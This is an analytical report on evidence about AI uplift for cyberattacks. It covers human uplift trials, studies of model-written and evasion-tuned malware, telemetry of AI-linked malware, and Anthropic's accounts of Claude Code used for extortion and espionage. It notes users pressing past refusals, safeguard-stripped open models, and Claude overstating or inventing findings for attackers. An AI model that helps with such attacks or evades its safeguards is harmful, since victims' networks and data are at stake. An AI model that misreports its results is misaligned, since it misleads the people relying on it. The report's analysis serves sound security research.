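Wan and colleagues called the uplift negligible, but their data don't support so strong a claim. They acknowledged that the volunteers' results varied so much that the trial could detect only large effects, so the 22% gain for novices might be real. Everyone also used Llama second, after an hour of practice, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. But some volunteers may have been rushing to get to meetings by then, or may have let Llama finish long answers for the observers' benefit, which would make it look less helpful. If half of the volunteers had started with Llama,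 the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the model.

The trial is reasonable evidence that Llama 3 didn't turn novices into competent hackers within an hour. Meta had an interest in a reassuring result because it was releasing the model for free, but it published the trial's weaknesses along with the numbers.

### The trial for the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND randomly assigned 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet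 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants tried to attack networks, exploit operating systems, and find and use software flaws. Three of the exercises were attack chains, which cover a whole attack.

The differences in chain completion rates with and without AI were mostly not significant. Almost everyone failed the harder chains either way, so those chains could measure very little uplift. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

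An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 of 40 novices finish without AI and 19 of 40 finish with it, a gain of 17.5 points. The standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.475 × 0.525 / 40), or about 10.7 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 4 points worse to 39 points better. "Not significant" here means that the trial can't rule out either zero effect or a very large one.

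Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. Because the comparison covers only people who finished, it could understate the gain for novices. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI group's average speed.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If they are right, models may increase the number of people who attempt attacks, an effect that a trial with a fixed number of participants can't measure.

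Half of the people with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of them had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards on. Someone using an equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed might get more help than these results suggest.

### No trial isolates malware writing

Both trials were about breaking into computers. Neither isolated the task of writing malware, and apparently no other public trial has either. Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Eight concerned biological, chemical and similar weapons, and only Meta's concerned hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI developers and listed only one trial, Anthropic's on bioweapons. The count was incomplete because it omitted Meta's trial, but it fits the impression that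 developers have studied uplift mostly in biology.

Academics have studied hacking competitions, but not in ways that measure uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 competitors through surveys and chat logs. The researchers gave all of them accounts with the same AI assistant, so the study is useful for learning how people use one but has no comparison group without it. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one novice with an AI agent attempted five challenges that 29 people had faced in the previous year's competition. With only one participant, the agent's effect can't be separated from that person's talent.

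*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that teams with AI solved Hack The Box challenges faster, but that the top human team solved more of them. Both sides of the debate could cite this result, but it measures uplift only if the teams were equally skilled to begin with.

A trial of malware writing seems feasible. Researchers could ask novices to build a harmless stand-in, such as a program that encrypts dummy files on a sealed test machine, and let the control group use any published code it could find. It would be hard to know whether success with the stand-in predicts success with real malware. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers check this kind of prediction on pairs of safe tasks before relying on it.

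Two biology trials show why the choice of task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.4 times.) But the trial with 153 novices, which required physical laboratory work, found no significant overall benefit. Similarly, a malware trial that ended when the program ran on a test machine could find large uplift while testing only the easier part of the job.

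### What counts as working malware

Without such a trial, people cite capability tests, in which "working" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the program runs, that it does what its author wanted, or that security products fail to detect it. Evading detection doesn't show that a program does anything, since even an empty file will get past any antivirus product.

*Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an early experiment in which researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite four kinds of malware into 400 variants. Of these, 211 compiled, meaning the computer could turn the code into a program. A program can compile and still do nothing useful, so this is a low standard.

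Four later studies applied different standards. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tested whether a model could rewrite existing Windows malware so that fewer security products recognised it. Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, had models write programs from 120 descriptions of malicious behaviour, for use in testing defences. Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, retrained models to write malicious scripts for PowerShell, a tool for automating tasks in Windows. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, studied very small models that malware might one day contain.

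| Study | Models tested | What "working" meant | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMalMorph* | One open model, Codestral-22B | The variant compiled and fewer scanners detected it, with a separate check of its function | 449 of 618 variants had lower detection rates |
| Saha and Shukla | Eight open coding models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters | The code became a program that could run, with a separate test of detection | 977 programs from 1,920 attempts, about 46% of them undetected |
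| Pianese and colleagues | Retrained open models with under 10 billion parameters | The script caused the same malicious events as real malware | Median overlap of 84.5% |
| Hortea and colleagues | Seven open models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters | The code passed functional tests | At least 99% for the best model and set-up, with five tries allowed |

All of these models are small, and several, including CodeLlama, Codestral and Qwen2.5-Coder, date from 2023 or 2024. Saha and Shukla left out closed models because those often restrict answers to malicious requests. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 could write.

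When the model's code for an LLMalMorph variant didn't compile, a researcher with malware expertise repaired it by hand. According to the paper, an attacker would need to know the programming language and how Windows works. The experiment is therefore evidence of what a competent programmer could do, not a novice. For three of the more complex programs, the variants typically reduced detection by 10 to 15%, so if 50 scanners had recognised an original, about 43 to 45 would still recognise such a variant. A product that monitors a program's behaviour might catch more.

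Some of the variants that scanners missed no longer worked like the original. In four programs that the researchers examined, at least 66% of the evasive variants still did what the original did. The paper also lists several earlier methods that made malware harder to detect without a language model, so a fall in detection alone doesn't show whether the model improves on them.

Saha and Shukla's more alarming figure of 46% undetected also needs a comparison. Any new program has an advantage against scanners that look for known files, whoever wrote it. Testing a set of new programs written by humans would show how much of the 46% was due to AI. Saha and Shukla also ran the programs on isolated machines and observed a wide range of malicious techniques, but a more useful measure of the danger would be the share of programs that both did their intended job and escaped notice.

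Pianese and colleagues came closest to measuring whether generated malware works. They ran each generated script and the real malware it was meant to imitate, then compared the malicious events that each caused. Their score is the number of events that both caused divided by the number that either caused. If two scripts share nine events and each causes one more that the other doesn't, the score is 9/11, or 82%. Almost half of the generated scripts (48.4%) matched the original completely.

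A novice would have trouble repeating this. The models worked from step-by-step descriptions that security analysts had prepared from real malware, which included the parts of Windows each step would use. The researchers had also retrained the models on a collection that included 817 real malicious scripts, so the results don't show what somebody would get from an ordinary downloaded model. Anyone who can assemble such a collection already has hundreds of malicious scripts and doesn't need a model to write more. A model might still help adapt them, but the overlap score measures how closely its output imitates existing scripts.

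Hortea and colleagues set two fairly simple tasks, listing the contents of folders and creating a backdoor. Their best results came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters when the request spelled out the procedure. They counted a success if at least one of five attempts passed, which is generous. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 62% of the time on each one would score about 99%. Malware that could test its own code might reasonably make several attempts, but Hortea and colleagues concluded that even the models they tested need too much computing power for widespread use in malware today.

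### How quickly a null result goes out of date

The finding from RAND's trial for AISI already seemed out of date four weeks later, when RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running as agents in Claude Code. The agents solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the agents needed only a little supervision when a process got stuck. People in the original trial had eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder exercises.

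The new experiment didn't include a new group of novices, so it was strictly a capability test. But the earlier trial had shown how people did on the same tasks without AI, a comparison most capability tests lack. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the exercises. This is an inference from what the researchers managed with simple instructions, but it is quite convincing. A smaller problem is that one model used progress that another model had left on a target, so not every run started from scratch.

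Models have improved since then. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened test network without human help. Anyone who cites Meta's trial as evidence about current models is relying on results from a 2024 chatbot that could only give advice.

The same thing has happened in biology. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial that had found no uplift. They found that the trial's models had often given novices wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The models' poor advice had therefore been part of the obstacle, along with the practical skill that laboratory work requires.

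Null results can be unreliable even when the model is current, especially if the sample is small. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the same task, drafting a plan to acquire bioweapons. In one, people with the model scored 2.1 times as high as people without it, a statistically significant difference. In the other, the ratio was 1.5 and not significant. Researchers disagree about how much evidence to demand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a strict threshold for claiming a new effect, one that chance would cross only once in 200 trials if the model made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the usual threshold of one in 20, with enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising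 a false alarm. Their reasoning seems better for deciding whether to release a model, though the strict threshold is suited to establishing a scientific fact.

They also suggest that a developer who wants to claim a model is safe should have to show that any uplift falls below a preset limit, not just that the trial found none. The choice of limit matters a great deal. Their example of an effect worth detecting is a ratio of 5, but a model that only doubled the success rate of many would-be attackers could do considerable damage.

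### From the test machine to a victim

A successful laboratory test doesn't show that anyone will come to harm. The malware studies mostly started with a clear description of what the program should do and ended when the researchers had run or scanned it, so they left out delivery and payment. The RAND exercises covered more of the attack, but their targets had no one to notice intruders and lock them out. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledged that testing only attacks also leaves out what AI does for defenders.

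Laboratory tests can also underestimate what a model adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model tested alone may be marked as failing when it gets stuck on a problem that a person could easily fix. Outside researchers have reportedly got better results from some models than the developers did before release, by giving the models better supporting software. A patient criminal with some skill might do the same.

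Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests are much more expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that fails against a bank's security team might still succeed against a dental clinic with no security staff.

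## How much AI-made malware reaches victims

Security companies' telemetry might show how much AI-written malware reaches victims, which laboratory tests can't. Unit 42 searched its parent company's telemetry for 405 malware files linked to AI and found 12 of them, or 3%, on customers' machines. Ten months earlier, people were repeating a claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how much of the malware that reaches victims came from a model.

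### The Unit 42 study

Unit 42 published its study on 25 August 2026. The 405 files came from VirusTotal, published research, and reports from WildFire, Palo Alto Networks' own service for examining suspicious files. Unit 42 deliberately made the collection broad, including files that merely carried an AI brand name. The researchers identified each file by its hash, an identifier calculated from the file's contents, and searched customer records for matching hashes.

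The main search used records from Cortex XDR, a product that monitors programs on customers' computers. It found the 12 files in organisations across three countries, and all 12 had set off alerts. A second search covered files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent to WildFire for analysis, and found about 15 to 20, or roughly 4%. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

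The files that never appeared on customers' computers fell into three groups.

- The largest consisted of demonstrations. Some ransomware in this group asked victims to pay into a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Other programs attacked only the machine they ran on, or kept a detailed log of their own activity, which a working criminal would switch off. Many had a single upload on record, from a university or a security research organisation.
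- Another group came from defenders, who upload well-known AI malware to check that their products catch it. Typically one organisation submitted the same file several times in a short period, often during office hours.
- The rest was ordinary malware with an AI brand name. Unit 42 called these files real threats to the people who download them, but not a new kind of attack.

The 3% figure is a useful correction for anyone who treats the number of AI malware samples on VirusTotal as a measure of attacks. But it depends heavily on how many of the 405 files were demonstrations and tests never meant for use against a victim, and Unit 42 did not publish that number. If there were 300 such files, for example, the 12 that reached a customer would be 11% of the remaining 105. The 300 is hypothetical, but we would need the real count to estimate from this study how often criminals' AI malware reaches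 victims.

### The 12 files

The 12 files belonged to five families, and their links to AI varied a great deal.

| Family | Files | What it was | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | 7 or 8 | Ransomware | Several researchers think a model wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | A fake recipe app that installed a backdoor | Unit 42 calls it an AI application, but describes only a recipe finder |
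| Oyster | 1 | A backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write such installers, without evidence about this one |
| Rhadamanthys | 1 | A data stealer | Earlier reporting linked it to an AI-enabled chain of infection |
| Fake part of the security product 360 Total Security | 1 | A program that kept itself installed by hijacking a Windows mechanism | It arrived alongside AI-branded bait |

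FunkSec's is the only family with reasonable evidence that a model wrote the malware itself. Unit 42 didn't suggest this for the last family. The study's most quoted conclusion is that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs. The evidence for this from real customers is therefore mostly one gang's ransomware, from the first week of January 2025. Unit 42 also had results from WildFire, which runs suspicious files on isolated machines, and reported that nothing in the whole collection required a new detection method. That is broader support, though many of those files were demonstrations whose authors weren't trying to hide.

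The study's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of fingerprints contains eight. Eight is probably right, since the other four families had one file each and the total is 12. The count matters mainly because Unit 42 took "seven distinct builds in six days" as a sign that a model was helping. But the variants shared the same underlying code, and eight builds in six days would be normal for a programmer working without AI. Programmers produce a build each time they turn their code into a program, which they may do many times a day.

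Recipe Lister reached far more customers than any other file, turning up in more than 50 organisations and causing over 9,600 alerts. It carried a real company's digital signature, so at first it looked legitimate to the product's file scanner. It raised suspicion because hardly any other software in those organisations came from the same signer and because its contents looked compressed or encrypted. WildFire then classified it as malware, which triggered the block.

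The 3% is a share of files, not of attacks or victims, so Recipe Lister has the same weight as a file that appeared on a single computer. If another of the 405 files had hit 5,000 organisations, the result would have risen only from 12 files to 13.

### What the 3% leaves out

The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they were more than a year old when Unit 42 published its study, which has "August 2026" in its title. Ukraine's cyber response team identified PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025, and Google first saw HONESTCUE in September, both after the records end. Unit 42 gave no dates for the 405 files as a whole. Any that appeared after June 2025 could not have been in the records, so they would have lowered the percentage regardless of how dangerous they were.

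Searching by fingerprint, or hash, finds only exact copies of a file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and criminals often change their malware between victims. The search would have missed a slightly altered copy of any of the 405 files, even if Palo Alto Networks' software had blocked that copy on a customer's machine. If AI makes such changes easier, this method will undercount AI malware in particular.

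The study also covers only one company's customers, all of whom had bought protection, so its records can't support Unit 42's statement that about 97% of the files "exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal". (A sandbox is an isolated machine for running suspicious programs.) A dental clinic with free antivirus software could have lost all its patient records to one of these files without Palo Alto Networks knowing. Elsewhere Unit 42 made the more careful claim that it had found no evidence of the files reaching a customer. Even among the company's customers, 97% is slightly too high, because the WildFire records contained at least three more of the files than the 12 found on computers.

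Palo Alto Networks sells the products that the study praises, and some of the files came from its own analysis service, so the sample leans towards malware that the company had already examined. Getting 12 alerts for 12 files is less impressive than it would be if a competitor had chosen the files.

The most serious omission is a comparison with ordinary malware. If Unit 42 had also taken 405 ordinary malicious files from the same sources, searched for them in the same way and found 60 on customers' computers, AI-linked malware would look unusually unsuccessful. If it had found 12, AI would seem to make no difference, and if it had found 2, the AI-linked files would look more worrying. Any of these results seems possible, because public collections are full of old, broken and one-off files whether or not AI was involved. Palo Alto Networks presumably has the records to make the comparison.

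*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026), SecurityWeek's report on the study, makes a claim about success rates in its headline that the study does not support. Measuring a success rate would require counts of attempts and successes for malware made with and without AI, and the study has neither. The headline's claim about faster development is not much better supported, since the study's main evidence for it is the dates and names of the FunkSec builds.

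The study is still decent evidence against the idea that more AI malware samples mean more victims. It also suggests that few of the AI-linked files researchers knew about were spreading among this company's customers in the first half of 2025, but it doesn't show whether that was still true a year later.

### The claim that 80% of ransomware used AI

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, made the opposite mistake by attributing 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" attackers. Two of its four writers worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk.

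They got this number by labelling eight gangs as AI users and counting every attack by those gangs. They did not examine the attacks for signs of AI.

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

LockBit had the most attacks and FunkSec the fewest. This method would count all 815 of LockBit's attacks as AI-enabled if someone in the gang had once asked a chatbot to translate an email.

The paper gave little evidence for its labels. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (75%), it cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of those advisories mention AI. For Akira, the paper cited a web page predicting that the gang would start using AI in 2025, after the period in question. It did have a proper source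 for FunkSec, the Check Point research, but FunkSec's 74 attacks were only 2.6% of the total.

The total also appears to leave out all but ten ransomware gangs. The paper presents 2,811 as the number of all recorded attacks, but a later table lists ten "AI associated" gangs, the same eight plus Play and Medusa, whose 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811. If the total covers only those gangs, the 80.83% is the share of their attacks that eight of them carried out, and using the paper's own longer list would have made it 100%.

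Some of the paper's examples are not credible. It described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as "AI-powered", apparently because they spread by themselves, which worms had done for decades. It also credited the REvil gang with using AI to set its ransom demands. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, denied this and noted that the gangs in question were active before the boom in generative AI.

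The claim grew stronger as it spread. In the body of the paper, attackers used AI, but in the summary AI "drives" the attacks. MIT Sloan promoted the paper with a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. By September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) was telling security professionals that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the figure came from comprehensive real-world data. Someone who read only that version could not have known that the researchers had simply added up eight gangs' attacks.

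At the end of October 2025, Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and Marcus Hutchins wrote that he had burst out laughing at the title. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October, about six months after it appeared. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported that the school also gave the blog post a more neutral title. An editor's note on the article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now says that MIT Sloan removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews".

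Gooding partly blamed commercial interests. The paper ended by urging organisations to use AI to manage cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells, and companies pay to take part in the MIT programme that published it. She also criticised surveys that present people's fears as evidence. In one, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, 38% of security leaders named AI-enabled ransomware as their greatest concern. That figure measures worry, and some of it may have come from headlines like MIT Sloan's.

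The critics had much better evidence, but it doesn't fully support their strongest statements either. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He based this on the records of companies that investigate break-ins, which consistently show that attackers got in with stolen passwords or through unpatched devices. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which Gooding cited, supports this. These records are strong evidence against the paper's claim that AI was automating whole attacks. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI helped write the ransomware, because an investigator can find the stolen password without learning whether the gang's programmer used a chatbot. FunkSec's programmer probably did. Nobody knows the true share for 2024, but there is no good reason to think it was anywhere near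 80%.

### How analysts infer that a model wrote the code

Both figures depend on someone deciding what counts as AI malware. When the malware doesn't contact a model, analysts usually have to judge from the code.

Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, described signs that malware is AI-generated in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026). In a malicious script, she looks for comments that explain every function in the same format, sometimes with emojis. Explaining every function is good practice in ordinary software, but malware authors have little reason to help whoever catches them understand the code. She also looks for status messages with the same structure and perfect spelling. Models add decoration that a criminal doesn't need, like the neat network report in the script that Huntress recovered. They may also invent facts, so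 a severity score for a flaw that nobody has officially rated is another clue.

Kaye said that not all code with these features comes from a model, and a careful programmer may write tidy comments out of habit. Leftover example names are even weaker evidence. Kaye has long seen them in malware whose authors copied code from the internet, and either a person or a chatbot can put them there. The forgotten example name in the Huntress script is therefore weaker evidence of AI use than the "100% Working" in its title.

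Analysts probably overlook AI-written code far more often than they mistake human-written code for it. Comments disappear when the author compiles the source code into a program. Status messages can survive compiling, but many authors then run the program through a tool that scrambles it to make analysis harder. An attacker can also delete the comments, or ask the model not to write any. Kaye said that, to her knowledge, she had never taken apart malware written fully by AI in her current job. That could mean that such malware is rare, or that it no longer looks like AI's work by the time it reaches her.

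Analysts can greatly undercount AI-written malware. Suppose that models wrote 200 of 1,000 malicious programs. Compiling hides the signs of this in 120 of them, and attackers remove the signs from another 40, which leaves 40 for analysts to recognise. Analysts also wrongly attribute 1% of the 800 human-written programs, or 8, to a model. They therefore report 48 AI-written programs, or 4.8% of the total, when the true share is 20%. If more attackers learn to remove the signs, the reported share could fall even while the true share rises.

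The number of files in a campaign can suggest that criminals used AI even when the individual files don't. Kaye works mainly on advertising fraud, in which criminals make mobile apps and game websites to collect money from advertisers. A campaign used to involve tens of apps, and now involves hundreds that look mass-produced. This is some of the better evidence that AI lets criminals produce more, because it compares the same kind of operation over time. But it concerns only fake apps, and producing hundreds of those is easier than producing one good piece of ransomware.

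### What official and industry figures showed by late 2026

More recent reports describe a sharper change, but mostly in attacks rather than in malware. The main exception is Kaspersky, a Russian security company, whose researchers said in August 2026 that models could write substantial parts of a malicious program, according to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026). They named two cases, FunkSec and a 2025 campaign called Revenge Hotels, in which attackers used models to write some of the code that infected computers and downloaded more malware.

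Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and Gadget's article doesn't count AI-written malware. It reports that Kaspersky blocked 5.7 million attacks from online sources in South Africa in the first half of 2026, and that 22.8% of Kaspersky users in Turkey encountered threats from the web. These figures cover web threats of every kind, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for figures on AI attacks because the headline is about AI and malware.

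The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, changed its message over the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Both this warning and what the agency said that day about AI-powered malware were forecasts. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found.

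Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The apparent conflict between the two November statements may be because reports of incidents took a few weeks to arrive. AI-assisted attacks could also have increased while the total stayed the same, if attackers used AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

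The UK cyber agency's "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks refers to attackers using AI agents, not to AI-written malware. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", packages that let AI agents run security-testing tools, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The agents looked for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks knocked services offline and others gave the attackers a foothold in the network.

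The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers no capability they lacked before, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It still credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Sceptics and worriers can therefore both quote the post accurately, but the accounts of it by Martin and Faisal give no figure for the size of the uplift.

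An attack of this kind may involve no malware until the intruder has a foothold, and perhaps none after that. So even if Unit 42 repeated its study with records from November 2026 and found 3% again, the NCSC could still be right about the rise. The agency also said that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, which should make its observations fairly reliable for now, but it warned that future versions might be stealthier.

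Martin reported that the FBI had already warned about Artex, the framework getting the most attention, and that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October. Like the NCSC's statement, the FBI's warning was about a tool for running attacks, and it doesn't imply that a model wrote any malware.

By December, some security companies were turning clients away because they had too much work, which they blamed on AI (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Not all companies agreed. A shortage of investigators is a sign that more organisations are asking for help, perhaps because more attackers are getting in or because managers are alarmed by the news. Determining what AI contributed requires examining individual break-ins.

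## New exploits and attacks run by AI agents

During 2025 and 2026, the evidence behind the warnings shifted from programs like BlackMamba to unknown flaws and agents that carry out attacks. Marcus Hutchins dismissed AI-written malware because so much malware is already public, but that argument doesn't apply to zero-days, which are flaws that aren't yet publicly known.

Attackers can get both in other ways. A government or a rich gang can buy a zero-day from a broker or pay experts to look for one, and anyone with enough money can hire people to do an agent's work. But these alternatives are expensive, while Hutchins was talking about free downloads. For exploits and agents, the "available elsewhere" objection therefore depends on how many attackers can afford the alternatives.

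Exploits for recently fixed flaws are an intermediate case. A skilled person can study the public fix to work out what was wrong, but there may be no exploit to download for the first days or weeks.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude looked for ways into the networks, collected passwords and helped the attacker move through the systems. It used stolen financial records to estimate how much a victim might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

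Plenty of people can do this work, such as reading a company's accounts or writing a threatening letter, but without Claude the extortionist would have needed to recruit some of them, trust them and share the money. Anthropic argued that one person working with an agent could now do as much damage as a team. If so, Claude provided labour that the extortionist couldn't have downloaded.

Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders have to trust its reading of its user's records. It is also unclear how many organisations the same criminal would have attacked without Claude. Even so, the case is better evidence of harm than most of the famous malware examples, because the AI had a large role and there were many victims.

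### The espionage report

Anthropic's November 2025 report described a more automated campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

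Anthropic also admitted in the report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, which some of the alarmed commentary left out. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80 to 90% figure is also less impressive because some of the work it counts was wrong.

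Security researchers complained mainly about missing evidence. Companies that report an attack usually publish technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that others can search their own records for them. Anthropic published no such traces, and Kevin Beaumont was still criticising the company for this later that month. He also said that existing products would probably detect the publicly available tools the attackers had used. Anthropic also had to correct its statement that the attack made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said that it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

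These are good reasons to call the report hard to verify, but a company might withhold traces to protect victims or an investigation, so they are weaker evidence that the campaign didn't happen.

Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group had a different objection, telling Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. His doubt was understandable in November 2025, when many professionals were struggling with refusals and unreliable answers, but later evidence has weakened it. Within months, RAND's researchers had agents solving whole attack exercises with simple instructions, and by late 2026 both Google and the UK's NCSC had reported agents in real attacks. The general claim that an agent can carry out most of an attack no longer depends on Anthropic's account, although the details of this campaign still do.

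### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's staff had given the model the source code of widely used programs and asked it to look for security flaws. The flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

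The OpenBSD flaw became the best-known example because of its age, but it only let an attacker crash a machine remotely, not steal files or install ransomware. A crash can still be costly if the machine is a company's firewall. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was more dangerous because it let a stranger on the internet take complete control of some servers. Mythos Preview found that flaw and wrote a working exploit without further help.

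Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The larger figure is therefore the better starting point for estimating what a similar search would cost an attacker. It is still small compared with the cost of hiring experts for months.

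Anthropic separately tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed at the time of the announcement, so Anthropic couldn't safely describe them. Instead, it published hashes of some of its reports, which would let it prove later that it had already written them. In April, outsiders could therefore examine only a few examples, all of which Anthropic had chosen.

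### The sceptics' case on Mythos

Some critics said the tests were too easy. They were right that the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. An exploit that works only without the sandbox would not take over an ordinary user's machine, so 181 is a poor guide to how many people Mythos Preview could have hacked. But both models were tested without the sandbox, so its absence doesn't explain why one succeeded so much more often.

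Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute had similar limits. The institute reported a "significant improvement" in Mythos Preview's performance on simulated multi-step attacks. The model completed one simulation, an attack on a small company network called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the network was weakly defended, the institute had planted a route through it, and no security staff were trying to stop the model. In another simulation, which involved industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems before reaching the equipment.

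The lack of defenders matters much more for these simulations than for the OpenBSD search, because each failed attempt to break into a company may set off an alarm. Someone searching a downloaded copy of OpenBSD for flaws can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

Other critics argued that Mythos Preview wasn't special. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, gave smaller models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. Results on the OpenBSD flaw were mixed. One small open model worked out most of the problem, while another that had done well on FreeBSD judged the OpenBSD code safe.

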